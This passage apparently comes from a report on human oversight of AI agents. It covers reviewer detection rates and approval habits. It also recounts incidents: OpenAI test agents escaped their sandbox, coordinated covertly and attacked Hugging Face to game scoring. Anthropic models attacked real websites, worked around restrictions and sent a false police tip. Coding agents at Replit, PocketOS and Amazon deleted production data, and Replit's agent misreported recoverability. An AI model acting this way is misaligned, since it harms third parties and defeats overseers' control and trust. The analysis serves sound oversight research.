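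The same data show that a person may add little to an automated check. Anthropic's software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught six, or about 5%. If the software's and the testers' mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a company should not assume that two imperfect checks fail independently.

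The software did less well on a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written earlier in 2026. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the software should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The experiment suggests that such review is uncommon when people have to approve one command after another.

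### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who has lost the skill to recognise a fault may miss it even when reading every line, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns about automation. Direct evidence on AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured doctors' performance without AI after they had become used to working with it.

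A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during the examination. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

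Examinations were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have become used to a prompt and looked less carefully without one, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Beginners may respond differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better on quality measures when they worked independently. But the study included only six doctors, too few to settle the matter.

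Reviewing code is a different skill from writing it, and engineers whose agents write most of their code may still practise reviewing every day. Engineers who approve changes without reading them are probably at greater risk of losing their skills, because they practise neither writing nor reviewing.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people to be careful does not seem to work, so researchers have tried changing the task. Wolfe's group tested seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling the volunteers how they had done. Volunteers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

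Airports already use a version of this remedy, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then reveals that the image was a test. Bainbridge opposed artificial failures, and the experimental results are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each image. That is a high standard because a second reader doubles the work, so planted cases may still help where only one person checks.

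Planted faults also let an organisation measure its reviewers' detection rate, which may be their most useful feature. If the company in the example planted ten harmless fakes a day, it would have 200 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate that rate to within about seven percentage points. The estimate would be reliable only if the fakes resembled the harmful requests that agents make and reviewers could not recognise them as fakes. The fakes would also raise the share of requests that reviewers ought to refuse from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

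Experiments have long supported rotating the people who monitor a system. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their performance declined, but people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did as well later as they had at the start. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing for a similar reason. In Anthropic's experiment, however, even testers who had seen few prompts caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Replacing tired reviewers with fresh ones would therefore have raised the overall detection rate by only a few percentage points.

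Another approach is to return an automated task to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discussed this idea, called adaptive automation, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested it in a flight simulator. Volunteers caught few automation failures in their first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes and afterwards caught significantly more failures than before. The experiment was too short to show how often people would need to repeat the practice over months of work. A software team could try something similar by having each engineer make a database change by hand every week, although this would take up time that the agents were supposed to save.

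People also check more after they have seen the automation fail. In a 2008 experiment, Manzey and two colleagues exposed some volunteers to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training and only told others that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Adding a second reviewer is a simple remedy, but it may help less than the arithmetic suggests. If each reviewer independently catches 33% of harmful requests, two would catch 55%, and at 82% each they would catch 97%. In practice, each may relax because the other is there, and the review by Parasuraman and Manzey suggests that working in a team does not remove automation bias. Reviewers are more likely to stay independent if neither can see the other's decision.

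### What Claude Code users approve

Outside the laboratory, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. About 62% of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

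Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, drew on millions of interactions to study how people's supervision changes with experience. The figures here come from jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it hands control back to the user.

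Automation complacency could explain the rise in automatic approval, but complacent users would probably not interrupt more. Experienced users may have stopped approving every small step because they would rather watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. The product's original settings required approval for each action, and Anthropic's researchers note in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves.

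Another of Anthropic's figures supports this more favourable reading. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of single commands, so they evidently do not approve everything they are shown. They may check plans more carefully because a mistake in a plan affects everything that follows.

Reviewers who are asked to approve fewer requests can also, in principle, catch more of the harmful ones. In the example with 1,000 daily requests, suppose that software selects 50 for a person to read. If those 50 include half of the harmful requests, and the person catches 82% of those because the pile is small, the company catches 41% of all harmful requests, compared with 33% when a tired reviewer sees all 1,000. The software would have to select at least 40% of the harmful requests for the change to help. This assumes that a smaller pile restores the reviewer's attention.

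None of the usage figures show that users step in at the right moments. People may interrupt because the agent is slow, or because they forgot to mention something. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more confident from the start than people who gave up. Reviewing a plan also does not protect against a harmful step that the agent adds later. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to put the same report on a public website, a step that no plan would have included.

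Anthropic compared harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which software approved the commands. A model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users may also have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. The figures suggest that manual approval did not provide much protection, but they cannot show how much harm it prevented.

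### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of how people's checking changes over time comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

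The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Automated review filled much of the gap.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
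| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled. The number with a written human comment still rose by about two thirds. People at the company were reviewing more changes than before, but a smaller share of the total.

A smaller share of the remaining reviews also included comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect from people with twice as much to review and little extra time, though it doesn't prove inattention, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

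Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and outages, as well as faults that take months to appear. For example, a change that exposes customer data may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

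The study also offers some support for the favourable reading. After adjustment for size, changes labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion, so reviewers were not simply approving AI-written code without checking it. The decline affected all kinds of changes as the volume grew, which suggests that workload mattered more than trust in AI.

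Evidence from public software projects is similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for it. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% to less than 30%.

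*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes through faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. In human work without AI, newcomers' changes usually take longer. The lighter scrutiny seems poorly placed, since maintainers have less reason to trust people who hardly know the code.

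When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. The analysis counts only changes that somebody chose to review, so it is compatible with the low review rates found elsewhere.

The usage records show that people are checking a smaller share of what agents do, but not whether they are skipping the right part. That is more plausible where an organisation has deliberately decided what to leave unchecked. The company with 802 developers introduced a formal route for automatic approval only late in the study, after human review had already become less common. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, set targets for the amount and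 thoroughness of human review, and track the code that nobody reads. A company that did this could plant faults in both the reviewed and the unreviewed changes and compare how many its people and its software caught.

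## Investigations of agent incidents at frontier AI developers

Usage records show how much of an agent's work people check, but not what an organisation does when somebody notices a problem. The best-documented case is at OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI, two outside research groups and several journalists have published accounts of the breach, but most of what is public about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. Anthropic has described smaller incidents involving its own models.

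### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not plan to release. Both ran in an isolated computing environment without the safeguards in customers' versions. The agents bypassed their restrictions, cooperated with one another without permission and, between 11 and 13 July, gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private source code repositories.

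OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the events, and a technical report that OpenAI published the same day gives a fuller timeline. Staff had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's account mentions no action |
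| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which had then broken down | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
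| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and began to investigate |

By the end of June, two groups of staff had seen agents exchanging messages. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the messages or realise how much they mattered. They handled the event as a break-in to one internal service. Staff blocked the weaknesses they had found, withdrew the stolen credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. The repair was quick and fairly thorough, but nobody had dealt with the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Similarly, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had kept changing clogged filters without finding out where the rust was coming from.

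*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) suggests that nobody recognised the whole problem because each group saw a different part of it and had a sensible response to that part. A researcher reading an agent's log would see odd model behaviour, a security team would see suspicious network traffic, and the people running the service would see an outage. OpenAI similarly explained that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident.

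Singh also compares the restart with the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. The comparison fits only partly, because the leaders at OpenAI could hardly have got used to messages they did not know about. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy better fits what happened on 5 July.

Normalisation is a more plausible explanation for 27 June, when the responders did know about the messages. Several OpenAI researchers later told outside investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If the responders already knew this in June, one more message board may not have seemed alarming. But the researchers may have realised it only in hindsight. OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff thought the run could continue. The decision to let it continue appears in the technical report but not in the shorter public summary.

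The test probably made trouble more likely. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could use more computing effort on a task were also more likely to join in. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or told agents when to give up, although unsolved tasks are also useful for detecting new abilities in later models.

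### Monitoring that did not cover the tests

OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and alerted staff to signs of trouble. The software covered many training runs for its most capable models and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, and software that blocks dangerous actions would have lowered their scores. The company later found that the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, but those conditions could also have changed what the test measured. Software that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not have this drawback. OpenAI attributed this gap in monitoring to its focus on coding agents rather than research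 work.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its researchers had used what they learned during the investigation to make that monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the version available in early July might have missed more.

The estimate also covers only the alert. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, traced it to the right test, noticed the message board and let the run continue. Another alert on 10 July would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently.

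On 27 June the run could continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it, just as NASA engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. OpenAI has since reversed this default for its most severe alerts, and staff must now pause the work unless they show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How OpenAI discovered its own involvement

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. By then, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

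The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack. After breaking into Hugging Face, some agents had attacked OpenAI's own research systems, where they eventually gained administrator access. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach, and said that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

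OpenAI's monitoring eventually detected an attack on OpenAI itself, but nothing had alerted staff in time to the attack on another company. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face or the FBI.

OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still running.

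### Warnings to OpenAI's executives

The late-May sighting and the June alert may never have reached senior managers, but an earlier concern about monitoring did. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to Business Standard's reprint of the article (2026), executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

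The reporters had seen the messages, so the exchange is well supported, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said that the company took every safety concern seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and acted immediately when outside researchers reported a flaw. He also said that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some of its AI development. But outside security researchers told the Times that the company had at first disregarded flaws they reported.

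The employees' warning was more specific than a general complaint about safety, because it identified the same gap that OpenAI acknowledged in August. It is less clear that the executives' decision caused the incident. They gave a release date as their reason for going ahead, but the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. It is also not known how many other warnings the executives received, or how many of those proved wrong.

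Even so, the reported reply is evidence of how OpenAI weighed safety against speed. Extending software the company already used would have taken computing power and perhaps some time, but nobody would have had to cancel the tests. Zohar's feedback trials suggest that such a reply can also affect how seriously staff take safety afterwards.

### What outside investigators could examine

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others could study it, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The outside advisers on the review included the security company CrowdStrike, which assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers.

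OpenAI also invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI systems, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

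They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid what they were doing. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, or its investigation and planned remedies.

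Shortly before the two sides agreed these terms, METR had described what such an investigation should involve, but OpenAI gave the investigators only part of what METR had described.

| What METR had asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
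| Complete records of what the agents did | They had about 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly more than 90% of activity on the main message board by their estimate |
| Interviews with staff | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training |
| An assessment of whether the company's remedies would work | OpenAI's remedies were outside the agreed scope |

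The investigators could not read all of this material. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and a token averages about three quarters of a word. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or 65,000 hours for the whole set. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours. The investigators therefore delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but said they might not have been able to tell.

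Their conclusions also depended on which records OpenAI supplied. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether an agent had used the message board. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" with the fuller data. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, the published account would probably have been quite different.

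The investigators checked whether the records were complete by trying to trace each message in a random sample of 100 to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is stronger evidence than the company's assurance that it had handed over everything.

Wijk and his co-authors also corrected the usual explanation in news reports, that the agents were stealing the answers to a test. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them, so that they could make their results look legitimate. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) presented this as one of the main findings. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and roughly 700 had joined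 the attack.

Critics mostly objected to the terms of the investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but complained that the company had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. They also admitted that a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their editorial decisions, though they stood by their findings. Singh argued that investigators need more time, the right to examine a company's decisions, and protection against losing access when they reach unwelcome conclusions.

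The narrow scope matters more than who paid or who edited the text. BP set up and paid for the Baker panel, which still examined how the company's managers had misread their own safety figures. Wijk and his co-authors had seven questions, none of which concerned what people at OpenAI knew, whom they told or why they let the tests continue. OpenAI's own report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. The dates in the first table above therefore come almost entirely from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the reasons behind the decisions.

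### The dismissal of staff involved in the investigation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. Korbak said the only reason anyone gave him was how he had communicated with METR.

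Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while the work was under way. They said Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account. She said she had asked the company to remove that access, had accidentally opened a sensitive message and had reported the mistake within minutes.

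OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about the facts, and it is not clear from the public record who is right. If Wang's account is accurate, she did what people in a just culture should do after an honest mistake. A company with a just culture can also punish repeated breaches of a rule that staff knew, which is what OpenAI says it did.

The effect on colleagues depends partly on what they believe happened. The three researchers, who are not neutral and offered no survey of staff, wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The next investigation will be a better test of whether staff still talk freely to outsiders.

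### Anthropic's searches of its own records

The first incidents Anthropic published, in July 2026, involved several of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during security tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. As in the shooting down of the Black Hawk helicopters, the people involved were relying on an arrangement that was not in place.

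Anthropic then searched far more of its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases, all in tests built by the same partner. In one, a model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic judged that the incidents were limited in scope and that each involved a single agent that kept trying to solve its assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what it had done. This makes them less serious than the attack by OpenAI's agents, which cooperated in large numbers and worked on ways to falsify their own records.

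Anthropic blamed the faulty setup only in part. When its researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic published the transcript, which lets outsiders study it and disagree with the company's interpretation, though the company still decides which cases they see.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal evaluations for cases in which a model had escaped its test environment. The search found no case in which a model reached outside systems through a flaw in Anthropic's own containment tools. It did find near-misses, in which models had used various faulty settings but had not broken into other systems.

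In October 2026 Anthropic reported a wider range of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of this happened during Anthropic's everyday use of its models, not only in tests. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

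In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune, Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

The tip did little damage, but the delay was much longer than the eight days between the start of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's alert. Hugging Face had noticed a large attack and announced it. But nobody was likely to trace a single message in a spam folder back to an AI company, so Anthropic had to rely on its own checks to discover it. Small incidents may go unnoticed for longer than large ones, even though they are the ones a company most needs to learn from.

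The two companies also had different weaknesses. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but failed to connect them or act on them. In Anthropic's account, the problem was more that people did not see events until a later search. Better alerts would help more with Anthropic's problem than with OpenAI's.

### What companies can establish about themselves

Before the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents. According to The Decoder, the agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, inventing results or covering their tracks. Also in May, OpenAI's internal team saw its agents exchanging messages. The industry therefore already knew of this general kind of behaviour,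 although the scale of the July attack was new.

杨 reports that Google and Meta, like Anthropic, have since disclosed cases in which their strongest systems left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company's knowledge. This suggests that OpenAI is not the only developer to detect incidents late. 杨 also reports that OpenAI had the most events that staff considered concerning, including more than ten that involved attempted break-ins, invented data or similar behaviour.

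These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies. A developer that runs more agents will have more incidents, and one that searches its records more carefully will find more of them. The total of 44 comes without the number of agents or the hours they ran, so readers cannot convert it into a rate. If the public and regulators treat a high count as proof of a bad safety culture, companies will have a reason to search less. Legal duties to report incidents could reduce the advantage of staying silent, but only for incidents that somebody has found.

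A company is still best placed to establish what its agents did, because it has the logs, understands its own systems and can question its staff immediately. Its account is also more believable where the company admits something embarrassing, such as the on-call advice of 27 June, or where another organisation has separate records. Hugging Face published its own technical account four weeks before OpenAI did, which made it harder for OpenAI to play down what happened on Hugging Face's servers.

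No such second record exists for a decision made inside one company. Managers have an interest in describing a failure as a technical surprise that new software can fix, and staff may hesitate to tell their employer that a release date influenced them. The employees' emails became public because the Times obtained them. An investigator who could demand messages and interview people in private might confirm OpenAI's account, but the company cannot confirm it itself.

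A company also cannot tell how many incidents it missed just by counting those it found. If Anthropic's search software recognises half of all cases like the four it identified, it has probably missed about four others, and if it recognises 80%, about one. Outsiders could measure the software's detection rate by planting fake incidents, as a company can for its human reviewers, and the company could publish the result beside its count.

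## Agent failures and working practice at companies that deploy agents

Companies that deploy agents often learn that one has gone wrong when a live service stops working, and few have the logs or specialist staff that a frontier developer can use to investigate. But software teams had routines for limiting the damage from mistyped commands and faulty updates long before they had agents. In the best-known failures of 2025 and 2026, at least one of these routines was missing or did not cover what the agent did.

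### Routines that predate agents

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, a manual on running large software services, has chapters on risk, releases, on-call duty and incidents. Engineers call the live system that customers use "production". They write and test changes in separate copies, usually called development and staging.

| Routine | What the team does | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
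| Least privilege | Gives each person or program only the access its task needs | Mistakes and stolen passwords, by limiting how far the damage can spread |
| Staged release | Sends a change to a few machines or customers first | Faults that testing missed, before they reach everyone |
| Change approval | Has a second person check a change before it takes effect | Errors that the author has overlooked |
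| Tested backups | Keeps copies away from the original and practises restoring them | Data losses that got past every other routine |
| On-call duty | Names an engineer who must answer alarms at any hour | Failures in progress, while they are still small |
| Error budget | Sets a limit on downtime and stops releasing new features once it is reached | A slow decline in reliability under pressure to release |
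| Blameless postmortem | Writes up the causes of a failure without accusing anyone | Conditions that could cause the same failure again |

A team that promises 99.9% availability for its service has an error budget of about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. If it uses up the budget by day 12, it spends the rest of the period on repairs. The budget makes one of Rasmussen's boundaries visible, but it only measures downtime, so an agent could delete irreplaceable records without using up any of it.

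Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide beforehand which events require a postmortem. Common triggers include any data loss, a long outage, and a failure that somebody found by hand because the monitoring missed it. Google reports that blameless reviews have made its systems more reliable, though it bases this judgement on its own experience rather than a controlled comparison.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

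In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did this during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

The agent was working in development but had permission to change the production database. The freeze was an instruction that Replit's software did not enforce. Least privilege would have kept the agent out of production, and change approval would have held the deletion until Lemkin agreed to it.

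The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The software engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. The news site The Stack quoted Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback included database changes. The backup worked, but Lemkin had evidently not practised restoring from it, so he had only the agent's claim to go on.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. His staff worked through the weekend and began automatically separating development and production databases, according to Tom's Hardware. Masad also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes, because it protects even customers who have never heard of the incident and does not depend on the agent following instructions.

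### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder described the incident two days later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it came across a login problem. It found a token, which is a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

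PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. A Railway employee replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the creation process did not make the choice obvious (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The Daily WTF, a website about programming mistakes, pointed out that even the narrowest token could delete storage in the environment where it managed domains. PocketOS could have limited the token to one environment, but not to managing domains.

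PocketOS's written rules for the agent prohibited destructive commands that nobody had asked for but, as with Replit's freeze, nothing enforced them. Customers who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used Railway's API, where deletion was immediate.

PocketOS's backups were in the same volume and were lost with it. The next most recent copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

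Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it eventually restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. If Railway had regularly practised this kind of recovery, it could probably have answered within an hour, which might have changed what PocketOS did that Saturday.

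Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane called for changes at Railway and Cursor but did not say how PocketOS would handle its own tokens in future. He was writing during the crisis, before he had the data back. As in the Replit case, the supplier made the main fix, and a small deploying company may have little choice but to depend on its supplier's default settings.

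### Amazon's outages and its account of them

Amazon builds coding agents, sells them and uses them on its own systems. In mid-December 2025, one of its services was down for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong access settings, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the outage affected only a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

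The two accounts largely agree about what happened. An agent with too much access deleted part of a live system, and no second person had to approve the change. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that mandatory peer review came only afterwards. Amazon confirmed that it had added peer review for production access, but The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

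In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. One kept customers from checking out for six hours, more downtime than a 99.9% availability target would allow in eight months. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that a briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The reference to AI was removed before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

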